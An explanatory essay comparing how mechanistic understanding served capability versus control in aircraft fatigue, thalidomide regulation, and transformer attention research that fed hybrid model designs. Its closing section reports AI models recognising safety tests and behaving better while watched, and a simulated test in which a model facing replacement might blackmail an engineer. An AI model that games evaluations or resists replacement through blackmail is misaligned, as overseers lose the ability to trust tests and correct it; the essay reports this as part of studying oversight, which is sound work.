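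Under safe life, an operator must replace every part before the weakest is likely to crack. Because the parts' lives vary ninefold, most of them still have many flights left when they are replaced. Damage tolerance lets the operator inspect the parts and keep the sound ones. It also let the Air Force certify lighter structures without a backup for every part.

Even so, fracture mechanics did more for control than for capability. Engineers use it to predict when a part will break, but it does not suggest a new kind of aircraft in the way that knowing about minority carriers suggested a new kind of amplifier. Regulators could also ground a fleet, so manufacturers had to show that a design was safe before they could profit from making it lighter.

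The distinction between capability and control is still useful here, but the same finding can contribute to both. Better prediction of fatigue improves control. It also shows how much of a safety margin is unnecessary, so a manufacturer can cut that part to save weight. Regulators as well as engineers decide how much the manufacturer may cut.

### The five questions

1. **Which came first?** Griffith's theory came three decades before the Comet, but it was not yet a method for predicting fatigue in aircraft. The tank test and fail-safe design came before the Paris law, and damage-tolerance rules came after it.

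2. **Would the gain have come anyway?** Much of the improvement in airliners would have, because fail-safe design relied on spare strength and experiments. Other engineers were also publishing formulas for crack growth around the time of Paris's work, so without him the delay would probably have been a few years. Without any such formula, regulators would have had to set inspection intervals largely from experience.

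3. **Did control need the mechanism?** Repeated testing found the Comet's weakness without fracture mechanics. But de Havilland's earlier test misled it because nobody had allowed for what the overload did to the metal. Predicting the growth of a hidden crack required some knowledge of the mechanism, though a formula fitted to measurements was enough.

4. **Who had reason to use the finding?** Almost everyone did. Manufacturers could lose their market after a crash, airlines wanted aircraft to last, and the Air Force both bought and flew its own. Civil regulators could withhold a certificate, which gave them more power than the early steamboat inspectors had.

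5. **How long did it take?** About forty years passed between Griffith's theory and the Paris law, and a little over ten more before the Air Force built its requirements on crack growth. Civil rules followed four years later. The limit of validity took another 22 years after the Aloha accident, even though engineers had understood the danger before it happened.

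## Thalidomide, drug law and the late discovery of its mechanism

Aviation regulators can ask a manufacturer to calculate how fast a hidden crack will grow, but drug regulators rarely ask for anything comparable. They want trials showing that a drug helps patients and that its harms are acceptable. Congress adopted the American version of this rule in 1962 in response to thalidomide, a sleeping pill that caused severe birth defects. Biologists did not find the protein that thalidomide acts on until 2010, so for half a century people had to control the drug without knowing how it worked.

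### A sleeping pill tested on rodents

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957. *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018) recounts that the company's researchers had been looking for an antibiotic but found that the compound put about 60% of patients to sleep. Mice and rats stayed awake, but they tolerated very high doses, which the company took as evidence of safety. Doctors also gave the drug to pregnant women for morning sickness.

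Many of these women had children with shortened or missing limbs, and often damaged eyes, ears or hearts. *The Thalidomide-Binding Domain of Cereblon Defines the CULT Domain Family* gives a total of over 10,000 reported cases in more than 46 countries. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently linked the defects to thalidomide by finding out what the mothers had taken. Neither knew how the drug caused them. Grünenthal withdrew it that November.

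### Frances Kelsey's objections

In September 1960 the Merrell company of Cincinnati applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined a month earlier, because her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. At the time, a company had to show only that a drug was safe, and the drug was approved automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected.

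In a memoir that the FDA published, Kelsey recalls that all three reviewers found problems. The chemist had unanswered questions about the drug's chemistry. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed thalidomide poorly, which might be why large doses did them no harm. Kelsey thought many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. The FDA told Merrell the application was incomplete, and Merrell had to resubmit it.

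Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. She wondered what up to nine months of the drug might do to a fetus if a few months could damage an adult's nerves. Researchers had recently found that fetuses and newborns can't break down some drugs as adults do. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy. Its representative argued that so many people used the drug, somebody would have noticed any problem.

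Kelsey asked for case histories of women who had taken it throughout pregnancy, and quite a small number would probably have been enough. If a drug harms a fraction *p* of the children exposed to it, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* births is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Later estimates put the risk at 20% or more for women who took thalidomide during the sensitive weeks of early pregnancy. At a 20% risk, the chance of 14 healthy births in a row is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. Detecting a harm that affected one child in a thousand with the same confidence would have required about 3,000 births. But a study of late pregnancy could have continued indefinitely without finding a limb defect, because the limbs have already formed by then.

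Merrell was still hoping for approval when it told the FDA on 30 November 1961 that the German company was withdrawing the drug. Kelsey admits she was very surprised. She had not been thinking of missing arms and legs, and her objection rested largely on the lack of evidence that the drug was safe. She had used some general biology to decide which question to ask, but she did not need to know the mechanism to refuse approval.

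Thalidomide entered the country despite the refusal. Merrell had given it to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug and told some of them not to bother much with keeping records. The FDA learned of about 17 affected children in the United States, roughly half of them harmed by pills obtained abroad.

### The 1962 law

Congress had been arguing about drug laws for years. After newspapers reported how widely Merrell had distributed thalidomide, it passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments unanimously. U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) made several changes:

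- Companies had to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled investigations".
- They could no longer sell a drug because the FDA had failed to object in time. The agency had to approve it.
- The government could require results from animal tests before anyone tried a drug on people.
- Doctors who ran trials had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent, unless they judged this impractical or against the patient's interests.
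- Companies had to keep records of how approved drugs performed, and the government could withdraw approval if new evidence showed a drug to be unsafe.

The law's six grounds for refusing a drug concern safety tests, evidence of effectiveness, manufacturing and labelling, but not how the drug works.

The new effectiveness standard would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. The rules on experimental drugs more directly addressed what had gone wrong in the United States. But the effectiveness standard had large effects on other medicines. According to the FDA, thousands of prescription products have left the market or changed their labels since 1962, many because they lacked evidence that they were safe or that they worked.

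In a controlled trial, doctors usually assign patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment, then count what happens to each group. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other respects, so a large difference in outcomes probably comes from the treatment, regardless of how it works. This black-box testing lets regulators approve drugs that nobody can fully explain. Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues reported in 2012 that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target, meaning the molecule in the body that a drug acts on, and that up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. These estimates depend on what counts as an explanation, since researchers may know which protein a drug binds without knowing why binding it helps the patient.

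### How thalidomide came back

In the 1960s Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Israel, gave thalidomide to patients with a painful inflammatory complication of leprosy. He was trying to help them sleep, but their inflammation improved as well. *A New Generation of IMiDs as Treatments for Neuroinflammatory and Neurodegenerative Disorders* credits his study with reviving interest in the drug.

In 1994 researchers found evidence that thalidomide stops new blood vessels from growing. Tumours need blood vessels, which suggested that the drug might treat cancer. Doctors first tried it against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in a 1997 trial, according to *Understanding CELMoDs (Cereblon E3 Ligase Modulatory Drugs)*. The drug worked, although biologists later found that it attacks myeloma cells more directly. The FDA approved thalidomide for the leprosy complication in 1998 and for myeloma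 in 2006. By then chemists had altered the molecule to make a stronger relative, lenalidomide, again without knowing its target.

American patients could get thalidomide only through a programme that required contraception and pregnancy tests. These restrictions improved control over the drug and also made it acceptable to sell, though most countries had abandoned it. They relied on knowledge of when thalidomide causes harm, which doctors had had since the early 1960s. Such restrictions have worked less well where medical supervision is weaker. *The Thalidomide-Binding Domain* notes that children in developing countries are still born with birth defects because thalidomide is used there to treat leprosy. More reliable supervision would probably prevent more of these cases than a better explanation of the mechanism would.

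### Cereblon and SALL4

Cells dispose of proteins by tagging them with a small protein called ubiquitin. A structure called the proteasome then cuts up the tagged proteins. Enzymes called E3 ligases attach the tags. A protein called cereblon is part of one of these ligases and determines which proteins the ligase tags.

In 2010 Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and their colleagues in Japan identified cereblon as a target of thalidomide. They attached the drug to tiny beads, mixed these with the contents of human cells, and looked at which proteins stuck. They then tested the drug on embryos. It caused fin defects in zebrafish and wing defects in chicks, as *Augmentation of Pectoral Fin Teratogenicity by Thalidomide* describes. To test whether cereblon was responsible, the researchers gave embryos an altered form of cereblon that thalidomide could not bind. *Thalidomide upper limb embryopathy* reports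 that the drug did not affect these embryos. The experiment meets the standard for mechanistic understanding used in the other cases, because the researchers changed one part and correctly predicted the result.

Researchers still did not know what happened after the drug bound to cereblon. The 2010 experiments suggested that thalidomide interfered with cereblon's normal work, and in 2015 *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* still presumed that it stopped the ligase from tagging proteins. In its effects on myeloma, at least, thalidomide does nearly the opposite. It changes the surface of cereblon so that cereblon binds proteins it would not normally bind, and the cell destroys them. *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide* (Asatsuma-Okumura, Ito and Handa, 2020) describes how thalidomide's relatives cause the destruction of two proteins, Ikaros and Aiolos, which stops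 myeloma cells from multiplying.

In 2018, two groups found a likely explanation of the birth defects when they showed that thalidomide also makes cells destroy SALL4, a protein that switches genes on and off in the embryo. *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4* (Donovan, An and colleagues, 2018) found that related drugs also make cells destroy SALL4, along with several similar proteins. People who inherit a faulty SALL4 gene can have limb defects so similar to those caused by thalidomide that doctors have confused the two conditions.

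SALL4 is probably not the whole explanation. The inherited condition differs from thalidomide damage in some ways, and the drug also affects other proteins that limbs need. Some experiments suggest that a substance the body makes from thalidomide, rather than thalidomide itself, destroys SALL4. *Neural crest induction requires SALL4-mediated BAF recruitment to lineage specific enhancers* cites evidence that only one of SALL4's two forms is vulnerable.

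The mechanism explains why the rodent tests were so misleading. *Thalidomide Inhibits Human iPSC Mesendoderm Differentiation by Modulating CRBN-dependent Degradation of SALL4* describes two small differences in the cereblon of mice and rats that interfere with the destruction of proteins such as SALL4. De Havilland had a similar problem with the Comet, because its strength test made the test cabin more resistant to fatigue than the cabins in service. In both cases, what was tested differed from what it represented in a way that nobody had recognised.

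But nobody had to find cereblon to improve the tests. In 1962 researchers at Distillers, the company that had sold thalidomide in Britain, produced similar deformities in rabbits. Regulators came to expect tests on pregnant animals of more than one species, usually including rabbits. Like the tests that had missed thalidomide's danger, these treated the drug's mechanism as a black box. They are less precise than knowing which species have the relevant form of cereblon, but they were available 48 years earlier and also help detect drugs that cause harm in other ways.

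### Drugs that destroy chosen proteins

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and blocking or changing its activity. Chemists can now use cereblon to make the cell destroy the protein instead, and they have done this in two ways.

One is to improve on thalidomide's own action. Iberdomide binds cereblon much more strongly than the older drugs. The myeloma specialist Sagar Lonial explains in CancerNetwork's *Will the FDA Approve Iberdomide in Relapsed Refractory Multiple Myeloma* that this destroys the target proteins faster and kills cancer cells instead of merely stopping their growth. The FDA (2026) gave iberdomide accelerated approval on 13 August 2026. In the trial, all patients received two other drugs plus either iberdomide or bortezomib, an established treatment. A very sensitive test found no remaining cancer in 41% of the 207 patients in the iberdomide group and 21% of the 213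 in the comparison group.

If the two treatments were equally good, chance would typically produce a gap of about 4.5 percentage points between groups of this size. The actual gap was more than four times as large. This calculation uses only the number of patients and their outcomes. Biologists know the drug's target well, but the FDA relied on the same kind of evidence as it would for an unexplained drug. In October, *Iberdomide Regimen Cuts RRMM Progression Risk by 51%, Trial Finds* (McCormick, 2026) reported longer-term results, in which patients in the iberdomide group typically went 42 months before their disease got worse or they died, compared with 20 months for the others. The FDA is due to decide on a related drug, mezigdomide, by May 2027, according to CancerNetwork (2026).

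The other, more ambitious approach uses PROTACs, molecules with two heads, one that binds an E3 ligase and one that binds a protein the chemist wants to remove. Holding the two proteins together gets the unwanted one tagged and destroyed. By changing the second head, chemists can target proteins that thalidomide would not affect. AACR's *First-in-class Protein Degrader Approved for ESR1-mutated Breast Cancer* reports that vepdegestrant became the first approved PROTAC on 1 May 2026. It uses cereblon to destroy the oestrogen receptor, which drives many breast cancers.

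So far the medical benefit of vepdegestrant is modest. Among 270 patients whose tumours had a particular mutation, the disease progressed after a median of 5 months on vepdegestrant, compared with 2.1 months on an older drug. It was too early to tell whether those taking vepdegestrant lived longer. The drug is still a very clear example of a capability gain from mechanistic understanding, because chemists designed half of the molecule to use the protein that Ito and his colleagues had found.

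They might have built something similar without it. Researchers published the first PROTAC in 2001, nine years before anyone linked thalidomide to cereblon, and chemists have also made PROTACs that use other ligases. Cereblon was especially useful because chemists already knew of small, well-studied molecules that bind it and work as pills.

### Has the explanation made drugs safer?

Chemists can now check in human cells whether a new compound destroys SALL4, before anybody takes it. *Molecular Glues* also suggests designing drugs that destroy the proteins involved in a disease but leave SALL4 and similar proteins alone. This could keep the benefits of thalidomide's relatives without the risk of birth defects.

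Patients still have to follow the old precautions. Iberdomide has a prominent warning about harm to the fetus, and patients can get it only through a restricted programme, as with thalidomide in 1998. But iberdomide is not a fair test of the idea, because it was in clinical trials before the 2018 discoveries about SALL4. A compound that spared SALL4 might still cause harm through another protein, so regulators would have good reason to keep asking for animal tests.

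Regulators use knowledge of mechanisms alongside such tests. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2026) for vepdegestrant bases its warning about pregnancy on the drug's mechanism and on a study in which the drug killed or deformed rat fetuses. There were no data from pregnant women. The mechanism helped the FDA warn about a harm before it had happened to anyone, which trials in people cannot do.

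### Drugs and AI models

Testing a drug does not change how it acts, so after a successful trial doctors can expect similar results in similar patients. Some AI models, however, can detect a test and may act differently during it.

AI models also change faster than drugs. Thalidomide is the same molecule that Grünenthal sold in 1957, so regulators can still use what doctors learned about it in the 1960s. Researchers in the iberdomide trial had followed patients for a median of 23 months, and an AI company may replace a model several times in that period. But developers can test copies of a model millions of times without endangering a patient.

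### The five questions

1. **Which came first?** The drug, the law and the return of thalidomide all came before the explanation. Vepdegestrant came after it.

2. **Would the gain have come anyway?** The use of thalidomide and lenalidomide against myeloma did come without knowledge of cereblon. Drugs that destroy chosen proteins would probably have arrived too, since chemists already had the idea and other ligases to work with, but perhaps years later.

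3. **Did control need the mechanism?** Mostly not. Doctors identified the cause of the birth defects, Congress changed the law and the FDA restricted the drug decades before anyone knew about cereblon. The mechanism explained why rodents had been a poor test, but rabbits had already provided a better one. Its main promise for control is in predicting harm before a drug reaches patients.

4. **Who had reason to use the finding?** Drug companies already had a profitable market in myeloma and wanted stronger drugs. They would also gain from a version that did not need such strict precautions, so their interests partly coincide with those of regulators. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, which gives companies a reason to pay for safety tests they might otherwise skip.

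5. **How long did it take?** The law came less than a year after Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide. Biologists took 53 years from its first sale to find cereblon, and another 16 passed before the FDA approved a PROTAC. Eight years after the discoveries about SALL4, their use in making safer drugs was still mostly a prospect.

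## Findings about attention heads and the design of language models

The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, dates from 2017. By 2021, researchers at Anthropic had explained how some of its attention heads, the components that move information between words, complete repeated patterns. They hoped this would help make models safer. Within about a year, engineers elsewhere were using the explanation to design a competitor to the transformer.

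### How an attention head works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head multiplies the activations by three tables of learned weights, which gives three shorter lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what kind of earlier token would be useful, the key describes what kind of information each token has, and the value holds the information to copy.

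The head compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* up to that point, and turns the results into weights:

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ)

A step called softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. The head's output for token *i* is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

Two heads in different layers can together form an induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if each word is one token and the text so far is "Vera Lopez phoned and Vera", the induction head makes "Lopez" more likely as the next word.

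1. A head in an early layer puts nearly all its weight on the previous token and copies it. The activations for "Lopez" now also record that "Vera" came just before.
2. A head in a later layer uses the final "Vera" as its query. Its keys describe what came before each token, so only "Lopez" matches. If the match scores 6 and the other four tokens score 0, "Lopez" gets a weight of e⁶ / (e⁶ + 4), or 99%.
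3. The value copied from "Lopez" makes the model more likely to predict "Lopez" next.

The procedure works for any two tokens, including random ones, so the model need not have seen Vera Lopez in training. Strictly speaking, "induction head" means the second head of the pair.

### The evidence that these heads matter

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most of what models learn from context. In this kind of learning, a model's predictions improve as the text goes on, while its weights stay fixed. This lets a user show a chatbot a few examples of a task and have it continue in the same way.

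To measure this, the Anthropic team compared how well models predicted the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (a unit based on the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token). It then rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. At that level, a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as much probability late in the passage as early on. Induction heads formed during the same short period of training. Models with only one layer, which cannot combine two heads in sequence, showed no such rise.

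Two further experiments tested whether the heads caused the improvement. In one, the team changed the design so that each key became a mixture of a token's own key and the previous token's:

new *k*ⱼ = *s* *k*ⱼ + (1 − *s*) *k*ⱼ₋₁

where the model learns the number *s*, between 0 and 1. This does the first head's job, so a single layer should be enough. One-layer models did then learn from context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training. In the other experiment, the team switched off individual heads in small models. In those built only from attention layers, almost all learning from context turned out to depend on induction heads.

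In small models, the researchers changed a part and correctly predicted the result, as Ito and his colleagues did with cereblon. The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not switch off heads in their full-scale models, and had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training. They acknowledge that something else could have caused both changes, such as the model learning to combine layers in general. Induction heads could also account for most learning from context when they first form but less of it by the end of training. Some heads went beyond literal copying and matched patterns that were only similar, which makes a larger role plausible but does not prove it.

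### The cost of long texts

Attention is expensive because it compares every token with all the earlier ones. If a text has *N* tokens, the work grows in proportion to *N*², so doubling the length quadruples it. Some alternatives need work in proportion to *N* log *N*, which slightly more than doubles. Ignoring constant factors, the numbers compare as follows:

| Tokens | *N*² | *N* log₂ *N* | Ratio |
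|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4 million | 22,000 | 180 |
| 64,000 | 4.1 billion | 1 million | 4,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 |

In practice, the savings are much smaller, because chips run attention very efficiently and the alternatives do more work per step. When a model writes text, attention also requires it to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, called the KV cache, and read them again for each new token.

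State-space models avoid both problems. They keep a summary of fixed size, the state *x*, and update it with each token *u*:

*x*ᵢ = *A* *x*ᵢ₋₁ + *B* *u*ᵢ

The output is a weighted combination of the numbers in *x*. These models did well on sound and other continuous signals, but worse than transformers on language.

### From the finding to H3, Hyena and Mamba

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the work on induction heads to find out why state-space models did worse than attention at language modeling. They trained small models on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In the second, associative recall, the model saw pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then a letter, and had to produce the matching number. They concluded that existing state-space models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after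 a particular token, and comparing tokens in different places.

"Hungry Hungry Hippos" introduces a new layer, H3, designed to recall earlier tokens and compare tokens across a text. It keeps a short memory of the last few tokens and a long memory of the whole text. If "2" follows "a", the short memory still contains "a" when the model reads "2", and a multiplication stores "2" in the part of the long memory reserved for "a". When "a" appears again, another multiplication retrieves the "2". This is close to what an induction head does, but H3 doesn't compare every pair of tokens.

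The table gives accuracy on the two tasks, and perplexity on web text for larger models of the same types. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A value of 20 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Design | Marker task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
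| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 nearly matched attention on real text as well as on the tasks. The tasks did not perfectly predict performance on text, though, because S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both tasks but did worse on text. A hybrid with attention in 2 of its 12 layers and H3 in the rest reached 19.6, better than the transformer. A larger hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times faster than a transformer of similar size.

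*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 and removed attention altogether. The paper describes its design tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". One of its models, with 335 million weights, matched a transformer while using 20% less computation in training. The Hyena layer was twice as fast as well-optimised attention at about 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast at 64,000 tokens. That factor of 100 is still far short of the factor of 4,000 in the table of costs.

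In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) used an induction task as one of two examples to show what earlier state-space models could not do. Those models updated their state in the same way for every token, so they could not selectively keep information. Mamba makes the update depend on the token. It generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size, and a version with 3 billion weights matched transformers twice as large.

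### The 2023 debate

H3 was one of the reasons Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post on whether to publish interpretability research. A second forum post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, called H3 a real example of a danger that had until then been mostly theoretical. It also quoted Hyena's acknowledgements, which state that the work "would not have been possible" without several inspirations, including Olsson's paper. The post's author did not expect this type of design to become the state of the art, but thought the example strengthened the case against publishing most good interpretability work.

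Chan replied that, as far as he knew, no idea credited to interpretability had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. He argued that attempts to build extra structure into neural networks usually lose their advantage as models grow, so H3 should not change anyone's mind much. He added that this did not make publication safe. If so few ideas last, each failure is weak evidence of safety, and a single success could matter a great deal.

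Another commenter thought the comparison with safety mattered more. They said interpretability had led to few lasting improvements in either capability or alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), and that many more papers had tried to use it for capability. This was one person's impression, which citation counts can test more systematically. The commenter expected general findings to help capability more, because it is the easier problem and more people work on it, and recommended studying models' values instead. Someone else objected that another way to improve capability may add little if many already exist, while a workable method for a problem that has hardly any could be very valuable.

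### Hybrid models in 2025 and 2026

Chan's reply was reasonable in 2023, but several major models now use hybrid designs. Raschka's *hybrid attention* describes how they combine efficient layers, which keep a fixed-size state, with a smaller number of attention layers. The table also draws on Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

| Model | Developer | Cheap layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
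| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 (largest version described) | Alibaba | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot | 20 Kimi Delta Attention | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 |

Some major models use these designs. Qwen3.5 is Alibaba's main model family. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's announcement of K3, reports that in July 2026 K3 trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall among the models it was tested against. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, has the same 69 low-compute layers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the full designs of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use similar layers.

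The best controlled evidence of a gain comes from *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which compares a hybrid and a full-attention model trained in the same way. The hybrid did better on the paper's tests. Since only about one layer in four kept a growing cache, it used up to 75% less memory for the cache, and it generated text up to six times as fast when working with a million tokens. Moonshot also reports that K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but that figure covers many changes, including new training methods and data.

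So Chan's expectation that such designs would not survive at scale no longer holds. Whether these models owe much to interpretability is another matter.

### How much the hybrids owe to induction heads

Most of the layers in the table use linear attention, which first appeared in 2020, before the work on induction heads. A linear-attention layer stores associations between keys and values in a table *S* of fixed size, and adds each new one to what is already there. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) identifies interference as the main weakness of this method. For example, if "Vera" goes with "Lopez" early in a text and with "Khan" later, the layer retrieves a mixture of the two.

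The delta rule, which researchers applied to linear attention in 2021, fixes this by first checking what the table already holds for the key *k* and then writing only the correction:

*S* ← *S* + β(*v* − *S**k*)*k*ᵀ

Here *v* is the new value and β sets the strength of the correction. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, "Khan" replaces "Lopez" completely. Gated DeltaNet adds a gate that makes the whole table fade at a rate that depends on the text. Kimi Delta Attention gives each channel of the table its own fading rate.

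*Kimi Linear* credits gating and the delta rule with most of the recent progress in linear attention. Neither its introduction nor its technical background mentions induction heads. But there is an indirect line of influence through H3, which influenced Mamba. Nvidia uses Mamba's successor directly, and *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced Gated DeltaNet as an improvement on that successor.

The early work may have made two lasting contributions to model design, one of them to how new designs are tested. Moonshot compared its new layer with rivals on a harder version of associative recall. Other researchers have found that results on this task correlate closely with performance on language. Associative recall dates from 2016, but Olsson's paper gave engineers a reason to think it mattered for language models, and H3 helped to confirm this.

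The other is the short convolution, a small filter that mixes each token's activations with those of the previous few tokens. The altered keys in Olsson's experiment are a convolution over two tokens, and H3 applies a similar filter to its keys. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Linear have short convolutions, and Raschka's *inkling architecture benchmark notes* reports them in every block of Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. Removing them from Kimi Linear raised its perplexity from 5.65 to 5.70, so they help a little. Convolutions are one of the oldest tools in neural networks, so engineers could easily have tried them here without knowing about induction heads.

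H3's own results suggest that hybrids would have worked well without the induction tasks. On its own, H3 beat the older Gated State Spaces layer by 3 points of perplexity. Once both had two attention layers, the lead shrank to 0.2 points, 19.6 against 19.8. The older hybrid, whose design did not draw on the induction tasks, also beat the transformer's 20.6. The attention layers apparently supplied most of what the less compute-intensive layers lacked, and leading models later adopted hybrid designs.

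Engineers also found important details by trial and error. Moonshot tried several ratios of cheap layers to attention layers:

| Cheap layers per attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

No theory of induction heads predicted that three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer would be best. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) also compared trained models, and recommended between three and six. Many groups were already looking for faster designs, and the finding about induction heads probably led them to better linear-attention layers some months sooner, perhaps a year or more, by focusing them on recall. Today's models would probably include hybrids even without that finding.

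### Attention sinks

When attention heads have nothing useful to copy, many put a large share of their weight on the first token, even if that token means nothing. Guangxuan Xiao and his colleagues noticed this in 2023 while trying to make models handle very long texts, and they called such a token an attention sink.

This happens because softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head cannot give every token a weight near zero. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, none of them relevant. If all the scores are 0, the head copies an average of all the tokens' values, which is mostly noise. If the first token scores 10 and the others stay at 0, it gets e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + 999), or about 96% of the weight. As long as that token's value is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. The first token suits this purpose because all later tokens can attend to it.

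This also explained why models had broken down when engineers tried to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache. The failure came once the first token dropped out. In the example, the other 999 tokens would suddenly share all the weight instead of 4%, so each would count about 23 times as much. Xiao's group kept the first four tokens along with the recent ones. Models then ran stably on texts of up to 4 million tokens, and up to 22 times as fast as with the earlier workaround of recomputing the recent tokens at every step. They still could not use anything from the discarded middle of the text.

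Gated attention deals with the cause by multiplying a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. This lets the model directly turn down a head that has nothing to contribute. In 2025 researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team compared about 30 variants of attention with gates and found that a simple gate on each head's output improved performance and greatly reduced the sinks. Qwen3-Next and Kimi K3 both have gated attention layers. In *Kimi Linear*, removing the output gate from the new layers raised perplexity only from 5.65 to 5.67, while replacing it with a different type of gate raised it to 5.81.

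The gates came in large part from trial and error, since the Qwen team found the best one by training many versions, and gates had been common in older kinds of neural network for decades. The fix for long texts depended more on the explanation. There was little reason to try keeping the first few tokens before anyone had looked at where the attention weight went, though somebody might have discovered by accident that it helps. Xiao's group wanted more efficient models from the start, so its result is a capability gain from understanding but not a capability externality as defined here.

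### Has either finding improved control?

Olsson and colleagues gave good safety reasons for their research. Learning from context makes it harder to predict what a model will do after reading a long text, and an ability that forms abruptly in training might be dangerous. But explaining why something is hard to predict is only a first step towards predicting it, and their work on induction heads has not led to a clear gain in control. Commenters in the 2023 debate listed safety techniques that had come from interpretability, such as adding a pattern to a model's activations to change its behaviour, but their examples came from other research.

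Research on attention sinks has not clearly helped control either. Removing the sinks may make attention weights easier to interpret, because less of the weight goes to a token that contributes nothing. Hybrid designs, which combine attention layers with linear ones, could make models harder to inspect this way. Researchers can read the weight an attention layer gives each earlier token, but a linear layer mixes information from all of those tokens into one table. Safety researchers may therefore have to rebuild some of their tools for these models, even though interpretability research contributed in a small way to their design.

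### The five questions

1. **Which came first?** The transformer came before the explanation of induction heads, and H3, Hyena and Mamba came after it. Linear attention and the delta rule, which the Qwen and Kimi hybrids depend on more directly, were slightly older than the explanation. Attention sinks were explained before gated attention became common in large models, but gates themselves were much older.

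2. **Would the gain have come anyway?** Most of it probably would. An older hybrid already performed almost as well as H3's, and many groups were working on cheaper attention. The method of keeping the first few tokens of a long text is the gain that depended most clearly on an explanation.

3. **Did control need the mechanism?** This case cannot answer the question, because neither finding has produced a clear control gain.

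4. **Who had reason to use the finding?** Every company that runs language models pays for computing power and memory, and AI agents that work through long tasks have made both more expensive. Olsson's paper was public, and the engineers who took it up wanted faster models. Safety researchers had no comparable product waiting for it, and no regulator required one.

5. **How long did it take?** H3 appeared nine months after Olsson's paper and Mamba a year after that. Large hybrids followed in 2025, about three and a half years after the paper, and Kimi K3 in 2026. No control use of similar importance had appeared by the end of 2026, nearly five years after the paper.

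## Reading models' internal states in safety audits and monitoring

Engineers used the findings about attention heads to build faster models, while safety researchers found no comparable use for them. By contrast, AI companies adopted tools for reading a model's activations largely because the evidence developers usually rely on, a model's behaviour in tests and its written reasoning, was becoming less dependable.

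### Why outputs may not be enough

Before releasing a model, Anthropic puts it in simulated situations where it could do harm. In one, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. The test is whether the model will blackmail him. If the model suspects a test, it may leave Kyle alone for that reason, and its good behaviour would then reveal little about what it would do in a real office.

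This problem interfered with a government investigation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied several models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of some results because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the conclusions. They also think Claude Opus 5.5 may have behaved better than earlier Claude models partly because it more often reasoned that somebody might be testing its alignment.

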